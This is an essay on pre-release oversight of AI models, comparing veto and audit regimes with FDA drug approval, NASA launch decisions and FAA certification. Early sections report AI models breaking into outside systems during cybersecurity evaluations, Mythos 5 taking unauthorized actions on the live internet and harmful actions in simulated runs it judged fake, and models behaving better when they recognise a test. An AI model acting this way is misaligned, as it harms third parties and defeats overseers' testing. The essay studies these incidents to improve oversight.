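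Anthropic regularly runs cybersecurity evaluations before it releases a model, and two of the four models involved were an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. A veto over the public launch would have come too late for those two. It would probably not have prevented the other incidents either, because the harm came from the testing, not from customer access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The oldest of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Two of the victims had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them in July.

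Government tests can also go wrong. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A hold adds weeks of testing, often with the model's safeguards switched off so that testers can see what it can do. The hold test does not include the risk from this added testing.

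A much smaller stop would have helped here. Anthropic now runs monitors that halt a test as soon as a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Interrupting one test for an hour has almost no downside, so by the logic of the hold test it is worthwhile even when the chance of real trouble is tiny. To prevent this kind of harm, an overseer would have to set conditions for the testing itself, such as proof that the environment is sealed, well before anyone asked for permission to launch.

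### How much the tests find

In both cases above that favored a hold, the four-week review is worth the delay only if it finds more than about 38 percent of serious faults. Nobody has measured this share, d, for AI models, but the incidents of 2026 give some idea of it, at least for dangerous behavior.

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave as it did. The company had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practiced on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now regards leaving out the practice tasks as a mistake.

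After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that resembled them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of the runs, compared with 12 to 39 percent for seven other Claude models. So testers could easily have found the fault if they had known what to look for. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

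The 82 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior. Also, whenever Mythos 5 did serious harm in these runs, it correctly described some part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. This makes such tests hard to interpret. A model that does harm because it thinks it is in a simulation may behave well in reality, or it may mistake reality for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did in the incident. Anthropic also warns that models may recognize a test and behave better than usual. It says that finding every such failure before release is an unsolved problem, and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

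Tests of what a model *can* do seem more reliable. Anthropic knew before the June 2026 release how well Mythos 5 could hack, so it restricted access to the model. According to the company's later checks, the filters on Fable 5, the public version, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

The public record probably makes testing look worse than it is, because a fault that testers catch before release seldom becomes news. Auditors could correct for this by listing the serious faults found in a company's models over two years, before and after release, and counting how many the tests found first. That share would be a rough estimate of d, which no overseer has now.

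Some faults will escape any test before release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clearer only once they are under way and which are costly to undo. When a model's faults can show up only after release, a longer review beforehand only adds delay. The overseer has to allow the release, watch the model closely, and try to keep the release easy to undo.

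### Releasing in stages

A company can learn from real use without exposing everyone if it gives a model to a small group first. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyzes such a policy. It starts from the premise that a tax on expected harm would not work, because developers and the regulator disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. Instead, the regulator chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the model to the public or withdraw it. Figueroa and colleagues cite 2024 work by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans, which likewise found that gradual adoption is often best for society when a technology may do harm.

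Under the hold test, a hold can have a larger net gain if vetted partners use the model in the meantime. In the case with lasting harm, a four-week hold prevents 31.8 of expected harm and forgoes 20 of benefit, for a net gain of 11.8. Suppose the company gives partners the model during those four weeks. If they account for half of its weekly benefit, the hold forgoes only 10. If they would bear a tenth of the weekly harm, their expected loss is at most 0.4. If their use also turns up as many faults as the review would have, the net gain rises to 21.4.

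The calculation assumes that the partners do not cause the lasting harm themselves, which is reasonable if the harm would come from criminals and the partners are security firms. It also assumes that partners run into the same faults as the public, which is often false. A bank's engineers, for example, will not discover how a model talks to a lonely teenager. When OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group of users in 2025, they seemed to like it.

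An overseer could step in at several points during a staged launch. A light check might be enough before the first stage, with the power to stop the release reserved for the step to general access. The overseer would have to limit the size of the early group, because otherwise a company could release the model to a thousand customers and call it a trial.

For an open-weight model, publishing the files is the most important stage. A developer could first offer the model as a service for some weeks, while F is low, and collect evidence from real use. Once the files are public, F rises sharply and W has no end. Holding back only the files would be less disruptive than holding back the whole release, because people could still use the model through the developer's own computers.

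## How the power to refuse changes an overseer's incentives

The hold test assumes a neutral overseer who measures the harm of a mistaken release and of a mistaken refusal on the same scale. But the people who run real reviews have careers, budgets and reputations to protect, and these suffer mainly from mistakes that other people notice.

When an audited program goes wrong, critics may ask why the auditor missed the problem, but the program's managers made the decisions. An overseer with a veto shares responsibility for every model it approves or blocks.

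| What happens | Auditor who can only recommend | Approver with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe model reaches users and does harm | Critics ask why the audit missed it, unless the report gave a warning | Critics ask why the approver allowed it |
| A safe model reaches users on time | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| An unsafe model never reaches users | The company gets most of the credit | Few people learn of a harm that never happened |
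| A safe model arrives late or never | The company made the decision | The company complains, but most people who would have benefited never know |

If an overseer approves a model that helps attackers, investigators may trace the attack to the model, and Congress will want to know who approved it. If the overseer delays a model that would have found a flaw, and attackers then exploit that flaw, people are unlikely to connect the attack with the delay. An overseer who wants to avoid blame therefore has an incentive to refuse too often. The company creates pressure in the other direction, because it knows what a delay costs it and will complain at once. The FDA, which has reviewed new drugs before their sale since 1938, has felt both pressures.

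### The FDA's reputation and the "drug lag"

In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Henry and Ottaviani trace the growth of the FDA's powers to two disasters. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, killed some 106 people, and Congress responded by requiring companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, a 1962 law gave the agency much more control over how companies test drugs.

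Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more safety data. President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal. Refusals seldom win such praise, and hers did because other countries had approved the drug and Americans could see the birth defects it caused there. An AI overseer would rarely have such a comparison, since companies tend to launch a model in many countries at once.

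Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in his book *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the FDA's influence comes from its reputation for protecting patients. A company that will need the agency's approval designs its trials to satisfy the agency years earlier, often without being ordered to. The same reputation makes an approval hard to reverse, because withdrawing a drug draws attention to the agency's mistake. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter called it a myth that officials simply want more power, and described an agency with sharp internal disagreements about what it can credibly do.

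By the 1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that new drugs arrived later in the United States than in countries such as Britain. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. It was hard to show that the missing drugs would have helped anyone. An essay hosted by the Cato Institute found "no obvious way to decide" between those who thought the agency approved drugs too readily and those who thought it refused them too readily.

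AIDS patients changed the argument in the 1980s because they could say exactly who was dying while the FDA deliberated. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes a speaker who credits them with showing officials that they were "protecting people to death". In 2014 the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, valued the longer lives Americans would gain from a more efficient FDA at about $4 trillion a year. That estimate depends heavily on how many more good drugs a faster FDA would approve, which nobody can observe.

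Defenders of the agency have two main replies. The first is that reviews were often slow because the agency had too few reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. If so, Congress could shorten the lag without weakening the veto.

The other reply is that the veto produces knowledge. Law professor Amy Kapczynski, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to find out in order to sell them. A count of delayed drugs leaves out this benefit, which extends to patients who take the older drugs that companies had to study.

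### Deadlines and rushed approvals

In 1992 Congress responded to the complaints about delay by passing the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and the agency promised to decide 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that offered an important advance and twelve months for the rest, until Congress cut the twelve months to ten in 1997. By 2002 the fees covered 47 percent of the cost of processing applications. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

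Unlike a contract in Portugal, a drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses its deadline. But the agency risks losing fees, and Congress and the companies find out immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. So the deadline gave reviewers a reason to hurry at the end of a review, and Carpenter studied whether this made drugs less safe.

He published the first test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. They estimated that the drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label. Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA challenged the findings in a letter to the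 journal, and Carpenter and his coauthors issued a correction.

The follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), is a better guide because it came after that dispute and covers more years. It first looks at when the FDA approved drugs. For important drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval in month six was eight times the chance in month four, and it fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month twelve under the first deadline and in month ten under the second. Because the peak moved with the deadline, it is hard to explain by anything else.

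They then compared safety records for 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, and they drew more safety alerts. Withdrawals are rare, so that estimate is imprecise. Based on its standard error, the odds could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32 times as high. For black-box warnings, the range is roughly 1.2 to 8.7.

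This is weaker evidence about safety than about timing. If a drug has doubtful trial results, the same underlying flaw may both keep it under review until the deadline and make it dangerous later. Carpenter and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing drugs that were alike in measurable ways, but they acknowledge they could not remove it. They also found some evidence of how haste might do harm. Under the deadlines, the FDA sent fewer drugs to its outside advisers, and staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish the labels that warn doctors about risks.

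Other researchers disagree about whether drugs approved near the deadline are less safe. A study of 222 new drugs and biologics, summarized in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, found that products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events afterward. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that FDA officials studied more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict withdrawals or boxed warnings. Only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the officials' study could easily have missed a real effect.

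*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings. Deadlines could still do harm, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have improved the average review while the deadline worsened some reviews finished just before it.

### A surge every December

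Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for signs that drug regulators rush approvals when no law requires it. If agencies spread their approvals evenly over the year, about 8 percent would fall in December. The actual share was 15 percent in the United States and 21 percent across the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States only, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries only. The researchers knew of no agency with a rule requiring this, and they think officials like to finish pending work before a break.

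Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The difference was larger in years when a larger share of approvals fell in December.

The objection that hard cases take longest applies less to this design, because the calendar has little to do with how long a particular review has run. Cohen and colleagues found that December drugs were no more novel than others. American drugs that would have been due in December if the FDA had kept to its schedule were also no worse, so it is unlikely that companies were timing their riskiest applications for busy periods.

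The measure of harm is rougher. Doctors, patients and companies report adverse effects unevenly, and popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. Controlling for the size of the American market did not change the result. From the reported deaths, Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cost 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year in the United States and the EU. The estimate is valid only if the drugs caused those deaths. It also excludes the patients whom earlier approval helped, so if agencies are normally too strict, looser reviews in December might do some good.

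Neither research team could study the drugs that the agencies refused, so their work cannot show how many good drugs a rushed reviewer turns away. But officials seem to have approved more drugs when time ran short, which casts doubt on the idea that approvers always lean toward refusal. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials did so because an agency can publish its number of approvals but gets little credit for a refusal.

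AI releases bunch together too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a leading model in the first three days of September 2026. An approver for all three would have faced three decisions in one week, with each company watching how long its rivals waited. Cohen and colleagues propose capping a month's drug approvals at twice the recent average, which would be hard to apply to a handful of models from competing companies. They also propose reviewing rushed approvals again soon afterward, before the drug goes on sale. For a model offered as a hosted service, the second review could follow the launch.

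### How much evidence a company gathers

So far the evidence has come from the reviewer's side. But the applicant runs the tests and pays for them, so a veto also affects how much evidence there is to review. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company gains the same amount from approval whether its product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains only if the product is good. Everyone sees the test results as they arrive. The company tests until confidence in the product rises to the evaluator's standard, S, or falls to a level s at which further tests would cost more than the chance of approval is worth. If confidence starts at q, the chance of approval is

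(q − s)/(S − s)

The company picks s, and a higher S makes it give up sooner. If neither side minds waiting, s is the solution of

K = g(S) − g(s) − g′(s)·(S − s), where g(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

and K compares the company's gain from approval with the cost of testing. The table below sets K at 3.91 and q at 50 percent. The evaluator gains 5 from approving a good product and loses 20 from approving a bad one, so it breaks even at 80 percent confidence.

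| Standard for approval | Company gives up at | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Evaluator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 93% | 32% | 55% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 98% | 48% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.20 |

The evaluator does best with a standard of about 93 percent. At 98 percent it approves almost no bad products, but the company abandons most of the good ones after one or two discouraging results.

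The evaluator has trouble keeping to the 93 percent standard because, once confidence reaches that level, it would gain by asking for more tests at the company's expense. A company that expects this will give up earlier or never begin. Henry and Ottaviani find that an evaluator who can commit to a standard in advance chooses a more lenient one than an evaluator who cannot, gets more evidence as a result, and leaves both sides better off. In their account, the 1938 law led to a system in which FDA officials could keep asking for more data, and after 1962 the agency could set its standards before the research began.

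In a third arrangement, the company makes a single request, which the evaluator must accept or refuse on the evidence available. If testing were free and nobody minded waiting, this would let through too many harmful products. When testing is expensive or delay is costly, Henry and Ottaviani find that this arrangement often serves society better than one with a stronger evaluator, because the company abandons fewer good products. The leading AI companies can easily afford the testing, so their main burden is the weeks of delay.

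An AI overseer with a veto should publish its standard before a company starts testing and resist raising it when the results come in. Officials reportedly wanted unbreakable safeguards for Claude Fable 5. In Henry and Ottaviani's terms, that is a standard of 100 percent, which no finite amount of testing can reach.

Everyone in the model sees the test results, so the model leaves out another way a veto could change testing. A company that tests in private could keep testing until it gets a good result and submit only that one.

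### Who investigates the approver

An overseer who approved a product has a reason to dismiss early warnings about it, and a stake in what an investigation finds after an accident. The painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate that the officials who approved a drug also decided what to do when safety problems appeared, and called this a conflict of interest. Government audit standards keep auditors out of management decisions to avoid the same conflict.

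American aviation divides veto and audit between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and can ground a plane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. Congress created the board in 1967 and at first attached it to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress made the board fully independent so that it could criticize the regulator freely. The department must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, but it may decline to adopt it.

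The DC-10 airliner showed the value and the limits of the split. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off one in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB correctly diagnosed the fault and published recommendations to change the door's lock and the cabin floor, but it had no power to ground the planes. The FAA, which had certified the DC-10 the year before, did not order the changes and let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, handle the door through its own bulletins to airlines. In March 1974 a door blew off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

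The FAA faced a similar choice after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. It told pilots how to respond if the same fault occurred. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It left the planes in service while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA was judging a design it had approved in 2017, so it had a certificate to defend. An agency without one might have made the same decision, since airlines often keep flying while a manufacturer prepares a repair.

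Separate bodies therefore ensure that someone else will publish an account of an approver's mistake, even if the approver is still reluctant to admit it. For AI, this would mean separating the office that investigates incidents from the office that can refuse a release, and giving investigators the approver's files as well as the company's. With only the company's files, they could learn what the model did without learning what the approver had known.

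### What companies tell an overseer who can refuse

A company has less reason to be frank with an overseer who might stop its product. Aviation provides some evidence. In 1975 the FAA set up a program for pilots and controllers to report near misses. The FAA soon recognized that people would hesitate to confide in the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 NASA, which has no such power, has collected the reports and removed the names.

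Boeing, for example, withheld information from the FAA. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, a flight-control system that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. The FAA officials they misled were deciding how much training pilots would need for the plane, and expensive training would have made it harder to sell.

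Neither case compares the same company under an auditor and an approver, and people hide things from auditors too. Carpenter's account of the FDA suggests that a veto's effect on disclosure depends on the kind of information. A veto works well for getting evidence that a company must produce to win approval, such as the result of a prescribed trial. But it may discourage the company from volunteering something the overseer did not know to ask about, such as an odd result from an engineer's own experiment.

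The evidence for AI is thinner still. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes sweeping pre-approval rules, argues that voluntary testing keeps government and companies collaborating. It notes that the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access for testing. But they agreed to this when they had little reason to think a test result would lead to a model being taken offline. They have had reason to think so since June 2026, and a company that finds a jailbreak in its own model may now hesitate to report it.

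An overseer could reduce the problem by penalizing concealed faults more heavily than reported ones. Suppose it usually delays a company's release by two weeks for a reported fault, but bars the company from releasing anything for six months for a concealed one. Reporting is then the better choice if the company expects the overseer to discover more than about one concealed fault in thirteen. Another option, based on NASA's arrangement, is for a body with no say over releases to collect voluntary reports and share the lessons without naming the company.

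### Would an FDA for AI behave like the FDA?

Proposals for an AI regulator modeled on the FDA have circulated since at least 2023. Supporters mostly emphasize how it would change companies' incentives. AI Now argues that drug companies obey the law because they cannot sell without approval, while large technology companies can treat fines as a routine business expense. Opponents have focused on the incentives of the officials. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* revived Henry Miller and David Henderson's 2007 argument about the FDA that regulators who do not understand a new technology will demand unnecessary tests to give themselves "cover should anything go wrong".

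The deadline studies suggest that an approver may also be too lenient. In the study of 222 drugs and biologics, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. An AI approver would have to answer for a delay within days, to a company with more than a billion users and to politicians worried about China. It might not have to answer for a mistaken approval until several models later, if anyone could trace the harm to the model at all. An approver with a deadline and too few staff would therefore probably approve too much, at least until a disaster. The FDA gained its strongest powers after disasters, and a new AI agency could go from lax to strict in the same way.

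Opponents also fear political abuse. The Cato Institute (2026), which favors limited government, predicted in July that an AI approver would be likely to punish companies out of favor with the administration. In another essay, on the White House's handling of AI models in 2026, Cato nonetheless credits the FDA's procedure with due process, some predictability and oversight by Congress, all of which it finds missing from the White House's approach. An official who must justify a refusal under a rule written beforehand will also find it harder to single out one company.

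## Pressure on the people who can stop a launch

The incentives behind drug approvals build up over years, but launch-day pressure is more direct because everyone can see the consequences of waiting another day. The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, questioned the managers and engineers who had argued the night before about whether to launch.

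### The night before Challenger's launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on some earlier flights, and the worst leak came on the coldest launch, in January 1985, when the joints were at about 53°F. Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing on the night of January 27, 1986.

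Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints at ignition. That evening they explained this to Marshall's managers on a conference call, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented their written advice not to launch below 53°F.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, thought the data did not support a temperature limit. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* points out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. George Hardy, another senior Marshall official, was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice against launching, but told Thiokol he would not launch over its objection. That gave Thiokol something close to a veto, so anyone who wanted to launch had to persuade it to withdraw the objection.

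Thiokol's team asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again but stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching. They did not ask the engineers to vote. The Online Ethics Center attributes Lund's reversal to pressure from both NASA and his own company's management.

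Lund later said that in earlier reviews Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt it had to prove they would fail. Nobody could have proved that with so few cold launches to go on. Once the burden of proof had shifted, the engineers' uncertainty counted in favor of launching.

Marshall's managers asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice president in Utah signed it and sent it by fax. When the evening ended, there was no signed record of the engineers' dissent. The officials who gave the final go-ahead did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

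Historians disagree about why the warnings went no further. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's account has dominated discussion of the accident. In that account, managers knew of a hazard and failed to tell their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in a 1996 book that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of flying with damaged seals had made the damage seem normal. The commission's chapter on the joint's history gives her some support by describing how NASA and Thiokol came to treat the flaw as an acceptable flight risk. If Vaughan is right, making managers report more would not have been enough, because they did not think they had anything alarming to report.

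### What the launch rules and the safety office missed

NASA's written weather criteria required an air temperature between 31°F and 99°F, and at liftoff it was about 36°F, within the limits. No rule covered the temperature of the boosters. Charles Stevenson, whose team inspected the shuttle for ice, told the Presidential Commission that the boosters had no "red lines", or limits that would stop a launch. At 2 p.m. the day before the launch, Mulloy had reported no constraints on the boosters, after a check of how the cold would affect batteries and a fuel system. The engineers had to argue for a new limit in a few hours, against people who wanted to fly the next morning.

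In July 1985 Marshall had also formally listed the seal problem as a launch constraint, which someone had to resolve or waive before each flight. Mulloy waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's, although he was also responsible for delivering the boosters.

After many hours of testimony, the commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the telephone conference, and none sat on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown. At Marshall, the head of safety and quality reported to the official who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware.

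A safety officer on the call would probably have known less about O-rings than Boisjoly did. But the officer could have taken the dispute past Marshall to the people in charge of the launch, which neither Thiokol's engineers nor Marshall's managers did.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

On February 1, 2003, a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that NASA had been pushing to reach a major stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and that the shuttle program paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. NASA (2006), a volume comparing the agency's accident reports, notes that the Challenger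 commission treated schedule pressure and weak safety work as secondary causes, whereas the Columbia board gave such causes equal importance.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a standard, so a project manager could no longer do what Mulloy had done. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

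NASA set up its technical authority in early 2005 under its chief engineer, who gave named engineers the power to rule on particular systems. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator that April, and within about a year he had spread the authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, many of them based at the field centers where NASA does its technical work. This kept decisions close to people who knew the hardware, but it also put the officials closer to the projects they were judging. NASA still divides technical authority this way.

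The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, formally recorded a "no-go" because foam might come off another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Neither official appealed, because they saw the danger as mainly to the vehicle. Discovery flew in July and came back safely.

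One safe flight doesn't show who was right about the foam. But NASA handled the disagreement much better than it had in 1986. The objections reached the top of the agency in writing. The person who overruled them did so under his own name and explained his reasons publicly, including his concern about the schedule.

### Boeing's employees as certifiers

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on the agency's behalf. Around 1,500 people did this at Boeing, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Boeing still paid these employees and decided their promotions.

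A House committee that investigated the two 737 MAX crashes obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the delegated employees who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and those who felt pressure did not necessarily approve anything unsafe. The committee also found strong commercial reasons for the pressure. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus, had hung a countdown clock in a conference room, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training.

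Government employees also gave in to pressure. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but their managers sided with Boeing. Replacing Boeing's staff with government staff would therefore not have removed the pressure.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with employees doing work delegated by the FAA, required the FAA to approve each person chosen for that work, and gave those employees FAA advisers to consult. It also barred the FAA from delegating the approval of certain critical features until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

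In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit that does certification work on the FAA's behalf. The panel found that the change left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. A law can ban threats fairly easily, but it is harder to prove that a small raise was retaliation. AI regulators would face the same problem if they relied on a company's own safety staff to approve releases on the government's behalf, which would be tempting because those staff know the models best.

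### Testing time for OpenAI's models

Complaints about rushed AI testing go back to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were done. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. Days after the release, its leaders had written that they did not yet know when they would meet their safety bar for future models and that it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators then asked OpenAI whether it let independent experts test its systems before release and how it protected staff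 who raised concerns.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with OpenAI's newer models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is partly persuasive, since a computer can run in an hour tests that used to take a team a week, but it is less persuasive for abilities that appear only after people have spent weeks learning how to draw them out.

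No similar count of testing days seems to be public for the 2026 releases, and the evidence about them is mixed. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities. At the time, Anthropic was insisting that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, and both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

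OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after that announcement, in the same week that its main rivals released updates. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had by then concluded that Astra did meet its Critical threshold for hacking, the first of its models to do so, and had strengthened the safeguards. The company slowed down because of a limit it had set in advance, but it still released the model.

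On September 22, OpenAI corrected some of the model's published scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). Readers of the safety documents at launch therefore had some wrong numbers, though a faulty health score is a minor matter and the correction does not show that anyone hurried.

The most direct evidence of schedule pressure comes from tests on earlier models. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites a New York Times report of this exchange. OpenAI later replayed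 the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. If that result is right, the better monitoring those employees had asked for might have given the company time to step in.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR in its Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on an effort to get AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable by humans. Jasmine Wang helped run the program that sets out the evidence for a model's safety.

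OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation. The company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A research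 leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

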